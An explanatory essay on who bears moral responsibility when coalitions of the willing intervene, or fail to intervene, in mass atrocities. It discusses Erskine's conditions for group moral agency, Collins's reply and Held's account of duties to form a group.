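# Coalitions of the Willing and Shared Moral Burdens

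## What is a coalition of the willing, and why is it hard to say who is responsible?

A coalition of the willing is a temporary group of states that choose to act together on one crisis, outside the control of any formal organisation. The best-known examples used military force or sent troops, against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, and over Libya in 2011. Politicians and commentators often call for such a group when a population is in danger and the United Nations is deadlocked, and they usually argue in moral terms that somebody ought to act. It is hard to say who has that duty, because a coalition that governments have yet to form has no body that can take decisions and answer for them, as a state's government can. Even a working coalition may amount to little more than several governments with the same aim.

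In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), the international relations scholar Toni Erskine examines the difficulty of saying who is responsible when a coalition of the willing acts. She defines such a coalition as a temporary group whose members select themselves, and often authorise themselves, to pursue a single purpose. No overarching organisation controls them while they act, even if they all belong to one. Most members are states, but a regional alliance such as NATO or a non-governmental organisation can also take part. The group has no established structure for making decisions as a group.

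### Where the label came from

The phrase "coalition of the willing" is probably older than the 1990–91 coalition that the United States led against Iraq, with UN authorisation, after the invasion of Kuwait. Erskine repeats a claim that the phrase first appeared then. But Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for a coalition of willing nations to support UN-endorsed peacekeeping as early as 1971. In May 1991 the magazine *The Futurist* was already crediting him with the phrase, as Bapopik (2003) pointed out on a linguists' mailing list in *Coalition of the Willing (1991)*.

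In March 1998 Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, applied the label to a very different kind of project, the campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines, in which he counted governments and civil society "as equal partners". Cooper (2004), in *Dueling labels in International Relations*, compared this use with the American one. Middle-ranking states such as Canada and Norway drove the landmine campaign together with a large network of campaigning organisations, and a similar alliance of some 63 countries pushed for the International Criminal Court. The American version ran from the top down, dealt with war, and left little room for neutrality. In November 2002 President George W. Bush told other governments to decide whether to join in disarming Iraq. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had already said, "The mission must determine the coalition." He thought a standing alliance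 would water the mission down until every member could accept it.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 made the phrase widely known but also damaged its reputation. Just before the invasion, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, announced a coalition of some 30 countries willing to be named and 15 that were not (Satterlee and Pasicolan, 2003, *"Coalition of the Willing" Already Larger than the 1991 Gulf War Coalition*). By 27 March the White House was counting 49. Costa Rica objected strongly to being listed, so at least one member disputed that it was willing. Since March 2025 the phrase has also referred to a group of about 40 countries that have pledged support for Ukraine and readiness to contribute to a peacekeeping force there.

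A war and a treaty campaign have more in common than their politics would suggest. Cooper found the same impatience in both. American planners wanted to escape NATO's committees, and the landmine campaigners wanted to escape arms control talks that had stalled for years. He also found that both kinds of coalition behaved more like social movements than institutions, constantly changing and prone to losing members when things got difficult. Erskine, who does not regard the Iraq coalition of 2003 as the standard case, counts both as coalitions of the willing. Grouping them together seems right for questions of responsibility, because the lack of a standing structure causes the problem, whatever the members are trying to achieve. The rest of her argument, though, concerns military rescue, where the stakes are highest.

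### With the Security Council and without it

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council is the body that can authorise states to use force for purposes other than self-defence, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Erskine sorts military coalitions by whether they have the Council's authorisation. A "subcontracted" coalition, a term she takes from the political scientist Thomas Weiss, has it, as the coalitions in East Timor and Libya did. A "vigilante" coalition acts without it, as the one built around NATO did in Kosovo. The second label comes from Chris Brown's comparison with vigilante bands, but Erskine uses it only to mark the missing authorisation, not to condemn the coalition. Whether unauthorised action can be legitimate is a separate dispute. She asks whether states might have a moral obligation to act, with or without authorisation.

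Even with UN authorisation, the members of a subcontracted coalition decide for themselves whether to take part, how to read the resolution and how to carry it out, and the UN does not direct them. She therefore excludes from the category operations under UN command, such as traditional peacekeeping forces, which are the UN's own way of acting on its decisions.

The UN also has no army. An expert panel on its peace operations wrote in 2000 that "the United Nations does not wage war" and that it had always handed enforcement to coalitions of willing states. So even when the Council authorizes a rescue, some group of governments must still volunteer to carry it out.

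### The responsibility to protect, in two versions

The moral language around these coalitions draws heavily on the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states must help protect a population from mass atrocity when its own government fails to. The principle grew out of events in the 1990s. UN members did not stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 or the massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN Security Council's approval. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, asked governments how they would respond "to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada responded by setting up a twelve-member commission.

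*The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, argues that sovereignty brings a duty to protect one's own people. If a state is unwilling or unable to do so, the rule against intervention gives way to an international responsibility to prevent the harm, react to it and help rebuild afterwards. The report allows military force only as a last resort, against large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing. The commissioners wanted every would-be intervener to ask the Security Council first. If the Council refused or stalled, the General Assembly, where all member states sit, could take up the matter in emergency session, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

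The Commission observed that interventions by coalitions with none of these approvals do not find wide favour, and judged that it could never build a consensus around proposals that accepted their validity. It then told the Council that, if it fails in "conscience-shocking situations", "it is unrealistic to expect that concerned states will rule out other means". It also warned that a coalition free of UN discipline might act for the wrong reasons, and that one that acted well might do lasting harm to the UN's standing. Erskine takes the Commission to acknowledge that vigilante coalitions may be necessary. That reading is a little generous, because the commissioners predicted that coalitions would step in and warned the Council about it, but did not give them permission. The commissioners also disagreed about how much room to leave for action outside the Council.

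At the 2005 World Summit, heads of state and government adopted the responsibility to protect in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the Outcome Document, limiting it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for its own population. Paragraph 139 gives "the international community, through the United Nations" a responsibility to use peaceful means to help protect populations elsewhere. The leaders used weaker wording for force, declaring themselves prepared to take collective action "through the Security Council" and "on a case-by-case basis". The UN's *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment that rests on older legal obligations. An essay from the New Lines Institute calls the principle both a licence and a leash, because it widened the grounds on which the Council may act and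 ruled out anyone else acting on their own.

The 2005 text does not mention coalitions of the willing. It allows a subcontracted coalition, because the Council can authorise one, but not a vigilante coalition. It makes the Council the only body that can authorise force, but does not cover what should happen when the Council fails to agree.

### Who can have a duty?

Syria is an example of that silence. On 19 October 2012, with the war in its twentieth month and an estimated 30,000 people dead, Annan's successor Ban Ki-moon said at Drake University in Iowa that the international community had a moral, political and humanitarian responsibility to end "the bloodbath". *Noon briefing of 19 October 2012* (Nesirky, 2012), the daily summary from Ban's spokesperson, began its account of the speech with the same claim.

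The international community has no government and no way of making decisions. The phrase could be shorthand, and Ban was more specific a moment later in *Secretary-General's remarks to Drake University*, when he asked the Security Council, the countries of the region and all parties to live up to their obligations, support the UN's mediator and promote a ceasefire. But the shorthand doesn't make clear which of them must do what, or whom to hold accountable if the killing continues.

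A moral agent is a being or body that can weigh moral reasons and act on them, and so can have duties. Most philosophers have applied the term only to individual human beings. Erskine thinks this is too narrow, because no individual can halt a genocide and organisations often make decisions that differ from what their members would each have chosen. She argues that most states and many intergovernmental organisations, including the UN, meet the conditions for being moral agents in their own right, but that the international community plainly does not. Assigning a duty to something that cannot act makes it harder to organise a response in time and to work out afterwards what went wrong.

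Responsibility has two senses here. Prospective responsibility is a duty to do something, or refrain from it, in future. Ban used this sense when he spoke about Syria. Retrospective responsibility is praise or blame for what an agent has done or left undone, as when Annan said that the international community was "guilty of sins of omission" over the roughly 800,000 deaths in Rwanda. The two are closely tied for failures to act, because blaming a government for not sending help implies that it had a duty to send it.

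A further principle, which philosophers usually shorten to "ought implies can", limits both senses. An agent can have a duty to do something only if it is able to do it. A person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to someone drowning, though they may well have a duty to shout for a lifeguard. To be able to act, a state needs its own capacities, such as troops and aircraft, and what Erskine calls enabling conditions, meaning circumstances that leave it free to use them. A state with a capable army still cannot act if every neighbour of the country in crisis refuses it passage.

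### The gap

The problem now follows in a few steps.

1. A population faces mass atrocity, its own government is failing it or attacking it, and only outside action can save it.
2. The United Nations neither sends a force nor authorises anyone else to send one.
3. No single state could carry out the rescue on its own.
4. Several states could do it together, but they have not formed a group, and a group that does not exist cannot have a duty.

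If duty requires ability, nobody has a duty to carry out the rescue, and nobody can be blamed for leaving it undone, even though a joint effort could have saved the people who died. Erskine finds this result unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. Avoiding it requires another way of explaining whose duty the rescue is.

Discussions of the UN tend not to distinguish between cases where it is unwilling to act and cases where it is unable to. If the Council could have acted but its members preferred not to, the UN has failed in its duty and someone is to blame. The population still has no rescuer, though, and we still have to ask who should step in next. A veto makes the case harder to classify, because a majority may be willing to act while the Council as a whole cannot.

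Erskine argues that a great power able to take military action alone may still be unable to protect a population at risk. Protection also requires an understanding of the local culture and politics, and the trust of the people under threat. She adds that governments tend to see unilateral action as less legitimate, which pushes even powerful states towards acting with others.

The reply is good and holds in most cases, but not all. Where one state could succeed alone, the duty falls on that state, which the political theorist Michael Walzer calls the "agent of last resort", and there is no gap to explain. The point about legitimacy is also weaker than the point about knowledge and trust, because criticism makes it harder for a great power to act alone but does not always make it unable to.

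Whether a coalition supplies the missing local knowledge depends on who joins. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty noted that countries in the region usually know the people and the background to a conflict better than outsiders, but that regional organisations have shown little enthusiasm for intervening against their own members. Coalitions also have military disadvantages. They tend to escalate gradually and hesitate over sensitive targets, and opponents have tried to divide them. A great power with the right partners may therefore be able to do what it could not do alone, but only if those partners agree to join.

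A state that cannot rescue a population by itself can still approach other governments, offer transport or troops, and agree to follow someone else's plan. Erskine argues that because states can do such things, each can have a duty to help form the group that could carry out the rescue. She maintained this view in *‘Coalitions of the Willing’ and the Shared Responsibility to Protect* (2020), where she wrote that the circumstances in which the duty applies may include military intervention without the Security Council's authorisation.

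## Can a coalition of the willing be responsible as a group?

States that have not yet formed a group cannot have a duty as a group. An existing coalition is a harder case. It has members, a purpose and often a commander, and when its aircraft hit the wrong building, people blame "the coalition" as readily as they would a government. Whether this makes sense depends on what a group needs in order to be a moral agent itself, rather than just a name for its members.

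### When an organisation counts as a moral agent

In the 1980s Peter French, a philosopher who wrote mainly about business firms, distinguished aggregates, which are mere collections of people, from conglomerates, which are organisations whose identity goes beyond the identities of their members. A queue at a bus stop is an aggregate, and it becomes a different one each time someone joins or leaves. An airline is a conglomerate, and it remains the same airline when half its staff change. French concluded that conglomerates are moral persons with the same standing as human beings.

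Erskine accepts the distinction but does not go as far as French. She thinks organisations can have duties, but that nobody owes duties to them. She draws on the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who compared the abilities of institutions and individuals and concluded that both can reason about ethics and act on the result.

In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) uses a more general test, which builds on his work with Philip Pettit. He defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of those beliefs. A thermostat qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on. A moral agent must also be able to weigh moral reasons, and to deserve blame for a particular act it needs access to the relevant information and real control over what it does. List thinks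 that firms, courts and states can meet all these conditions if they have the right internal procedures.

List argues against treating a company's "beliefs" as only a manner of speaking, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Game theorists, for example, modelled the Cold War as a contest between two rational players. If a good explanation requires some property, he argues, we have reason to think the property is real, though other considerations could still defeat that reason. Pettit (2023) likewise treats states as group agents.

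The view also has a practical attraction, which List illustrates with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, but the law required an individual culprit, and no individual's legal responsibility came close to matching the harm. If the company itself was an agent, it could be held responsible.

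List also warns, and this matters for coalitions too, that we cannot conclude that a group is responsible for a disaster just because we dislike the thought that nobody is. If the pedestrians, the police and the local council all behaved properly before and during a freak stampede, nobody is to blame for it.

He also separates group agency from joint action, in which several people carry out a shared plan. Two friends who carry a sofa downstairs act together, but we need not suppose that the pair is a third agent who also carries it. Much of the argument about coalitions of the willing is about whether they are more like the ferry company or the two friends.

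Some followers of Immanuel Kant would say that not even a company is a moral agent. An entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains that, on their view, a moral agent needs an inner life or an enduring self. A collective may have neither, which would make it a quasi-moral agent at best. List agrees that groups have no conscious experience, but he thinks this counts against giving them rights for their own sake, not against holding them responsible. The Kantian doubt does not help settle whether coalitions are moral agents, because it applies equally to states, which the writers who disagree about coalitions all count as moral agents.

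### Erskine's five conditions

In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* Erskine turns these ideas into a checklist. A group is an institutional moral agent, her term for an organisation that is a moral agent in its own right, if it has:

1. a corporate identity, meaning an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
2. a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a policy different from the positions of some or all of its members;
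3. the means to turn group decisions into action;
4. an identity over time;
5. a conception of itself as a unit, so that it is not only outsiders who see it as one.

A group that has all five still needs enough independence from other agents and outside constraints to act. Its members remain moral agents, so a minister can be to blame for an order while the state is to blame for the policy behind it.

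The second condition matters most, because it separates a group that decides as a group from one whose members happen to agree. Erskine took the idea from French and brought it closer to Pettit's account, though she describes her version as less stringent than his.

### How a group can decide what most of its members reject

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have agreed to intervene in a neighbouring country only if atrocity is imminent and force can succeed. Each state votes on whether each condition is met.

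| | Is atrocity imminent? | Can force succeed? | Should we intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members think that atrocity is imminent, and two think that force can succeed. But two oppose intervention, because B doubts that force can succeed and C doubts that atrocity is imminent. If the group adopts the majority view on each question, it contradicts itself, because it holds that both claims are true and that it should intervene if they are, yet refuses to intervene.

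The states can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to intervene. They then do not intervene, and as a group they have no view on whether atrocity is imminent or whether force can succeed. Alternatively, they can vote on those two claims and let the decision follow from the results, which List calls the premise-based procedure. The group then intervenes, although a majority, B and C, think it should not. A group that follows this procedure meets Erskine's second condition.

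If three states vote on two claims and a majority accepts each, at least one state must accept both and so support the outcome, because each claim can have lost only one vote. With three claims, each state can reject a different one, so that none supports the outcome. List gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant did a certain thing, whether the contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different question. A majority answers yes to each question, so the premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable, although every judge thinks the defendant is not.

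The problem is general. List reports a proof that a democratic group that follows its majority on each of several connected questions cannot be sure of staying consistent. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that professes purposes will face this problem and has to solve it by reasoning as a group. He also argues that groups that do so are subjects with their own intentions.

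The difficulty disappears if the group decides by consensus. In *Deliberative Democracy and Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit has in mind groups that can decide without a unanimous vote. If all three states must agree before the group accepts a claim, the group will accept both claims only when every state accepts both, and then every state already favours intervening. In the example, the group would accept neither claim and would do nothing. This matters because coalitions of the willing mostly work by bargaining towards consensus.

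### A coalition against the five conditions

Erskine finds that a coalition of the willing has difficulty meeting the first condition because people attach so much importance to who has joined, as in the 2003 dispute over Costa Rica's place on the American list. Even in the campaign against landmines, where people focused more on the collective than on individual members, it mattered greatly who was listed.

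The second condition is the bigger obstacle. Erskine describes established organisations as having codified rules and settled practices for making policy. Coalition members negotiate until they agree, and they cannot bind a member who disagrees. In the voting example, nothing would oblige B and C to send troops. They would drop out, and A would have to go alone or give up.

Failing the second condition makes the third hard to meet, because there is no group decision for the members to carry out. They can carry out their own decisions, and they can choose to follow a lead state, whose officers usually run the military side through a single chain of command. But the lead state often lacks full control, because the other members' forces keep their own chains of command and their own rules of engagement (instructions on when they may use force).

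A coalition that governments have not yet formed fails the fourth condition, identity over time. Erskine adds that, since such a coalition could not have had a duty, nobody can blame it afterwards for failing in one. Once a coalition exists, it has some continuity, though the amount varies. The coalition against Iraq in 1990–91 included liberal democracies, traditional Arab states and more radical ones such as Syria, which made a lasting association very unlikely. Many members of the Kosovo coalition of 1999 already belonged to the same regional and international organisations, and continued to afterwards. While a coalition is operating, someone must have the duty to see that it fights proportionately and does not target civilians. The coalition's short life does not settle who has this duty, so Erskine relies on the first three conditions to argue that the coalition itself does not.

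A coalition easily meets the fifth condition because its members have chosen to join and have openly committed themselves to a common goal. Erskine does not count governments listed as members without their knowledge or consent.

In her account, a group can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. NATO, which is permanent and has a standing council, comes closer than any coalition, although she lists it only as a possible moral agent. She concludes that coalitions of the willing still fall short. Duties to intervene, and blame for intervening badly or not at all, belong to the members, and we cannot "coherently talk about assigning duties or apportioning blame to the coalition itself." She is uneasy about stopping there because members can achieve things together that none could achieve alone, so she turns to the philosophers Virginia Held and Larry May.

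### Collins's objection: General Texas

In *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?* (2014), the philosopher Stephanie Collins replied to Erskine's article in the same journal. She imagines that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey form a coalition to intervene in Syria and need a consensus on which officer will lead. The governments rank the candidates as follows.

| | United States | Saudi Arabia | Turkey |
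|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gen. Washington | Gen. Riyadh | Gen. Ankara |
| Second choice | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas | Gen. Texas |
| Last choice | Gen. Riyadh or Gen. Ankara | Gen. Washington or Gen. Riyadh |

The three governments negotiate and give their reasons. None changes its preferences, but all compromise, and General Texas gets the job. His orders are badly thought through, and many soldiers and civilians die. Collins supposes that the governments could reasonably have foreseen this.

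Some of the blame belongs to General Texas, but Collins asks who is to blame for appointing him. Each government can truthfully say that it wanted someone else, that it did not make the decision, and that, given what the others wanted, the choice was General Texas or nothing. The three governments appointed him together, and she thinks we can make sense of the appointment only if we treat them as a group that makes decisions. She concludes that the coalition made the decision and is to blame for it.

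Collins thinks this affects punishment too. Punishing the coalition could mean reforming it, dismantling it, or publicly naming and shaming it. Punishing its members would mean naming and shaming three separate states, which she considers inappropriate because the need for a unified decision left each state so little discretion.

Erskine finds that coalitions fail four of the five conditions. Collins argues that each of these findings rests on the claim that coalitions decide informally, and part of that claim is that their decisions do not bind the members. If "bind" means that the law requires members to comply, Collins accepts the point but finds it unhelpful, because a theory of which groups can be responsible should guide the law and so cannot take its answers from the law. If "bind" means that members have committed themselves to comply, she argues that coalition partners are as committed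 as we can reasonably expect the members of any group to be, which is firmly but not unconditionally.

Collins also complains that Erskine never distinguishes formal from informal decision-making, and that the handbook Erskine cites on the subject uses "formal" in many different senses. So Collins tries defining a formal procedure as one that always turns the same inputs into the same result. Negotiation fails this test, but so do legislatures, since nobody could predict the exact wording of a law just from knowing what wording each legislator preferred. Many states' decisions come out of negotiation, yet Erskine still counts states as agents. Collins concludes that a group needs a decision procedure to be an agent, but that the procedure can be much looser than Erskine allows.

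Collins's later work shows how loose a group with duties can be. *The Tripartite Model*, the first chapter of her book on group duties (Collins 2019), describes three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch. One of them, Laura, would prefer sushi but joins the consensus on burgers. If everyone guesses wrongly about what the others want, they may end up eating pizza that nobody wanted. Collins counts the friends as a group that can have duties because they treat the result of the conversation as settling what they will do unless something outweighs it, the conversation works differently from each friend's private way of deciding, and each of them walks to the pizza place as a member of the group.

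States working together on an invasion can qualify in the same way. Collins's book, however, uses the word "coalition" alone to mean a group with a common goal but no decision procedure, which in her view cannot have duties of its own.

This makes Collins more permissive than French, who, as she reads him, requires a company to have unchanging policies. She is also more permissive than List and Pettit, since she admits groups that decide only by unanimity and groups in which one member decides for everyone.

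Collins, in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, agrees with Erskine that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that only groups with sufficient structure are moral agents. So even if she is right about General Texas, her argument covers only existing coalitions, not cases where governments never formed one.

### Did the coalition decide, or did its members?

Erskine's article came out before the reply and does not answer it. The answers given here on her behalf use her conditions but are not her own. The further arguments made on Collins's behalf are also not Collins's own, except where they come from her later chapter.

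The complaint about the word "formal" is too quick. Erskine says a coalition lacks codified rules and established practices, which a legislature has. Legislators bargain over the wording of a law, but the constitution has already settled who may vote and how many votes are enough, and the law then applies to those who voted against it. A coalition's members bargain without such rules. Collins could still ask why written rules should matter when friends at the beach manage without them. That seems a fair question, and the best answer is probably that the procedure must be able to reach a result over a member's objection, whether or not its rules are written. This brings us back to the second condition.

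Whether the coalition meets that condition depends on what "position" means. If a state's position is what it would most like, the coalition meets the condition and Collins's argument succeeds, because General Texas was no government's first choice. If a state's position is what it is prepared to accept, the coalition fails the condition, because he became commander only when all three governments had accepted him, and any one of them could have stopped the appointment. In the voting example, B and C neither want intervention nor accept it, and the group intervenes anyway.

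The second reading fits Erskine's text better. She says that coalitions cannot bind the whole group to proposals that depart from some members' positions. If "position" meant only a first preference, that would be false, since governments in coalitions often settle for their second choice.

Apart from her wording, there is another reason to prefer the second reading. If a buyer offers 80 for a bicycle, the seller asks for 100 and they agree on 90, neither gets the price they wanted. Each can truthfully say that, given the other's position, it was 90 or nothing. Nobody concludes that they have become a third agent that set the price. If the story of General Texas proved that a coalition is an agent, it would also prove that the parties to every bargain form one.

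Collins's later account contains a reply to this. A buyer and a seller make one deal and part, whereas the members of a group agent commit themselves to a procedure and let its results settle what they will do. A coalition whose members meet every week for a year to decide where to send their troops, and then follow those decisions, is more like the friends at the beach than like a buyer and a seller. But the story of General Texas includes only one decision, so it does not show that the coalition is a group agent.

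Collins can also appeal to decisions that outlast the agreement behind them. Suppose three governments agree by consensus in March on rules for bombing near towns. By June all three want different rules, but they cannot agree on which. If the March rules stay in force until a new consensus replaces them, the coalition's policy in June is one that no member would now accept. So even on the stricter reading, a group that works by consensus can depart from its members' positions, as long as the members keep to old decisions while they argue about new ones.

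Coalition members may not keep to the March rules, because they can leave. That alone does not disqualify a coalition from being responsible as a group, since a state can leave NATO too. The problem is that a coalition member can usually stay and still ignore a decision it dislikes, by keeping its aircraft on the ground. If governments do this, the March rules apply only to those that still accept them, and the coalition effectively has no group policy.

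The stricter reading creates a problem for Erskine's side, though. NATO decides by consensus, so a test that excluded every consensus group would exclude NATO as well. Erskine could point out that NATO is permanent, and that a lasting organisation with settled procedures can review its past failures and revise its rules, which she says temporary coalitions cannot do. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it depends on permanence and the ability to learn, and no longer on whether the group can overrule its members.

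Collins's point about punishment is less convincing than her point about decisions. She excuses the members because the need for consensus constrained them. Yet each of them could have refused, and in her story they could all have foreseen what General Texas would do. A government that accepts a commander who will foreseeably get civilians killed deserves blame for accepting him, even if it argued for somebody better. The excuse is stronger if refusing would have meant abandoning the people the coalition had come to save. Even then, two governments could have given way and accepted the third one's general, so each of them could have acted differently. If each had acted reasonably, then, as List warns, wanting a culprit would not mean there was one.

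Punishing a coalition would also be hard in practice. List suggests that states can punish organisations with fines on their assets or restrictions on their licence to operate. A coalition usually has no assets of its own, and its members plan to disband it anyway. Erskine notes that nobody can punish a group that no longer exists. A coalition with Security Council authorisation has something like a licence, which the Council could in principle withdraw. In that case punishing the coalition would differ from punishing its members, as Collins says.

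General Texas is therefore a poor example for Collins, because his appointment was a single bargain that any party could have blocked. Her case is stronger for coalitions that last, make many decisions, and have members who stick to those they have come to dislike.

### Lead states and joint headquarters

Usually one member leads a military coalition, and the group's decisions are that member's decisions. Collins would still accept such a coalition as a group agent if the other members had committed to following the leader. List and Pettit, as she reports them, would not, because the group has no views apart from its leader's.

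The lead state is responsible for its orders. Each follower is responsible for putting its forces under those orders, and for leaving them there if it becomes clear that the orders are wrong. This account seems complete without counting the coalition as an agent, so Erskine's verdict looks right for coalitions of this sort.

A coalition with a joint headquarters, however, could meet Erskine's second and third conditions, at least in choosing targets. Suppose officers from several countries choose targets every day under rules their governments agreed on beforehand, and the headquarters can order a strike even if one member's officers object. If that member's aircraft then fly the mission, the coalition has reached and carried out a decision that one of its members rejected. If the headquarters checks its information carelessly and civilians die, it makes sense to blame the way the coalition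 works, much as the inquiry into the ferry disaster found fault with the whole company.

The same coalition may not be an agent when it comes to starting or ending the war, because each government decides that for itself. Erskine does not discuss this possibility, but it follows naturally from her view that groups can meet the conditions by degree. Collins also expects borderline cases, and says it is often impossible to pinpoint when a protest movement becomes organised enough to count.

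Governments often don't give a headquarters this much power, since they keep their own chains of command and can refuse particular missions. To classify a coalition, one would have to find out whether its headquarters can give an order over a member government's objection, and whether that member's forces would obey. Where the forces can refuse, responsibility for the strike falls on the governments that went along with it.

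## How can states have a duty to do together what none can do alone?

A state that cannot carry out a rescue alone can only have a duty to do something smaller that it can do by itself. Erskine found a model for such a duty in a 1970 article by the philosopher Virginia Held, who asked whether we can blame strangers for standing by while somebody dies.

### Held's passengers and passers-by

Held called people who share a time and place but have no way of deciding together a random collection. Passengers on a train are one example, and pedestrians on the same pavement are another. In one of her cases a passenger in a subway car beats and strangles another while five strangers look on. Two or more of the five could very probably have stopped the attack without serious injury, but none of them moves. Held thought we could blame them. Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities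 to Protect*, finds four conditions for such blame in Held's article:

1. The strangers face someone in dire need, and the danger is grave enough to demand a response.
2. They could save the person by acting together, though none of them could do it alone.
3. The right action is obvious, and anyone could foresee that it would do good.
4. They could carry it out without discussing it first or organising themselves, and it leaves no room for disagreement.

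Held wrote that the collection is responsible, and then that every member is, though perhaps "in significantly different proportions". Schmid (2016) quotes and criticises this passage in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. Erskine finds Held's wording ambiguous but also takes her to be blaming each member.

States almost never meet the fourth condition. Erskine finds it difficult to imagine governments acting together without planning. Her nearest example is each state cutting its own carbon emissions, and even there an effective policy would take negotiation. If Held's argument covered only cases like the subway car, states would have an excuse whenever the action required was complicated.

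In Held's second case, three strangers are walking down an isolated street when a small building collapses and traps a man inside. He is bleeding from the leg and needs a tourniquet, but they can't reach him without moving some beams, and each beam takes all three of them to move. Each stranger proposes a different plan, and the man bleeds to death while they argue, although any of the plans would have saved him.

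Held blames the three for failing to adopt a way of deciding how to move the beams, when drawing lots would have been enough. She does not blame them for failing to move the beams, because they disagreed about how to do it and so her fourth condition does not hold. People who cannot yet act together may still be able to gain that ability, and we can blame them if they don't try.

### What changes when the passers-by are states

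Erskine thinks Held is too lenient with the three strangers. If any plan was clearly better than none, each of them should have dropped their own and helped with somebody else's, and they needed no decision method. If moving the wrong beam might have killed the trapped man, or all four of them, they would have had good reason to hold back until they had thought it through together. Erskine also doubts that three strangers could turn themselves into an organised group before a man with a bleeding leg died.

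Both objections weaken when the strangers are states. The nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011 and the mass killings in Rwanda and Syria were far more complicated than three beams, and some responses to such crises make them worse, so governments do need to deliberate before they act. They also often have time to, because genocide tends to follow warning signs. Its organisers stockpile weapons, incite hatred and describe their victims as vermin. Erskine notes that a Rwandan radio station in 1994 and Muammar Qaddafi in Libya in 2011 both called people cockroaches.

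But the appeal to complexity limits what the comparison with the street can show. Held's third condition requires the right action to be obvious and its good result clear, and international crises, as Erskine describes them, do not meet it. So the comparison cannot show that states must intervene, only that they must put themselves in a position to find out whether intervention would help, and to carry it out if it would. A coalition that met, studied the options and concluded that bombing would kill more people than it saved would have done its duty. Erskine does not say this explicitly, but it makes her view easier to accept, because a government can agree to it without deciding in advance to go to war.

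The appeal to warning also has a difficulty, because early signs are often ambiguous and a government that waits for certainty uses up the time it had to act. In remarks on ignorance that Schmid also discusses, Held excuses a visitor who rings a doorbell without knowing it will set off a bomb, but not a man who throws an explosive through the window of a house and then says he didn't know anyone was home. A government that could have listened to the broadcasts and did not is more like the second man. How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it is deciding. Several weeks of incitement on the radio may not justify sending troops, but they easily justify calling other foreign ministries.

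Erskine also changes the kind of group that is needed. Held wanted the strangers to become an "organized group" with officials, a vote or customary procedures. Such a group could itself bear blame, but states would need far too long to build one in the middle of a crisis. Erskine points out that Held's urgent examples call for a looser group, which can discuss what to do and coordinate its members without being a formal organisation. She draws from Held a duty to help set up a group of that kind.

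### May's middle position

Erskine draws on Larry May's *The Morality of Groups* (1987) to describe this looser kind of group. Peter French had divided his aggregates, collections that are nothing more than their members, into those that share a place and time and those that share some feature. He thought that we can describe what either sort does by listing what each person does. May agreed about people who merely share a place, but not about mobs and amateur sports teams, whose solidarity allows their members to do things they could not do separately. For example, it makes sense for a goalkeeper to roll the ball out to a defender only because the defender is there.

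May called his view a middle position. He held that groups do not exist in their own right, but that we often cannot understand their members as acting in isolation, so we should analyse groups as "individuals in relationships".

Erskine adopts only part of this. She thinks that some organisations are agents in their own right, and she has to, because the individuals in her coalitions are states. She acknowledges that May could not accept that. She also denies that solidarity can replace a decision procedure or that an informal group can itself act or intend. She worries that if we merged the members' intentions into one, we might treat each member as complicit in whatever the group appeared to do. On her view, every action of a coalition is the action of some member, provided we remember that the members were acting together.

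Erskine keeps little of May's account beyond the ideas that a group can be more than a bus queue but less than an organisation, and that its members can do more together than apart. She does not require solidarity, which would in any case be a poor description of what joined the United States and Syria in 1990.

### Joint purposive action

Erskine defines joint action as action whose outcome could not have come from simply adding up separate acts. Some joint action needs very little cooperation. The subway passengers only had to grab the attacker. She reserves the term joint purposive action for the more demanding kind, which takes prior deliberation and special coordination. The members of a group can act in this way if they have:

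1. compatible interests, though not necessarily the same motives;
2. a willingness to cooperate;
3. the capacity to deliberate, however informally, so that they can coordinate their actions when it is not obvious what to do.

Any joint action requires the first two to some degree, but only purposive joint action requires the third. In 1990 the members of the coalition against Iraq needed compatible aims. In practice, they all had to want Iraq out of Kuwait, but they did not need to agree on why. They also had to talk, because they could not improvise a military campaign the way the passengers might have improvised a rescue.

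Erskine derives shared responsibility from this capacity. Each member holds this responsibility separately, for what they can achieve only together. A coalition's members have it even though the coalition itself has none.

### The argument step by step

Erskine presents her argument in prose over several pages. In numbered form it runs roughly as follows.

1. When a government fails to protect its population from mass atrocity, outsiders have a duty to protect it.
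2. In the case at hand there is no viable alternative to an informal group. The UN and other standing organisations will not or cannot act in time, and no single state is both willing and able to.
3. Several states could protect the population if they planned and acted together.
4. Each of these states can help to bring the group together, and can then do its part.
5. The cost to each would not be unacceptably high.
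6. If a duty would otherwise go unmet, and several agents could meet it only by acting together, each of them has a duty to help form a group that can act and then to do its part.
7. Each of these states therefore has a duty to help form a coalition and then to take part in an effective response.

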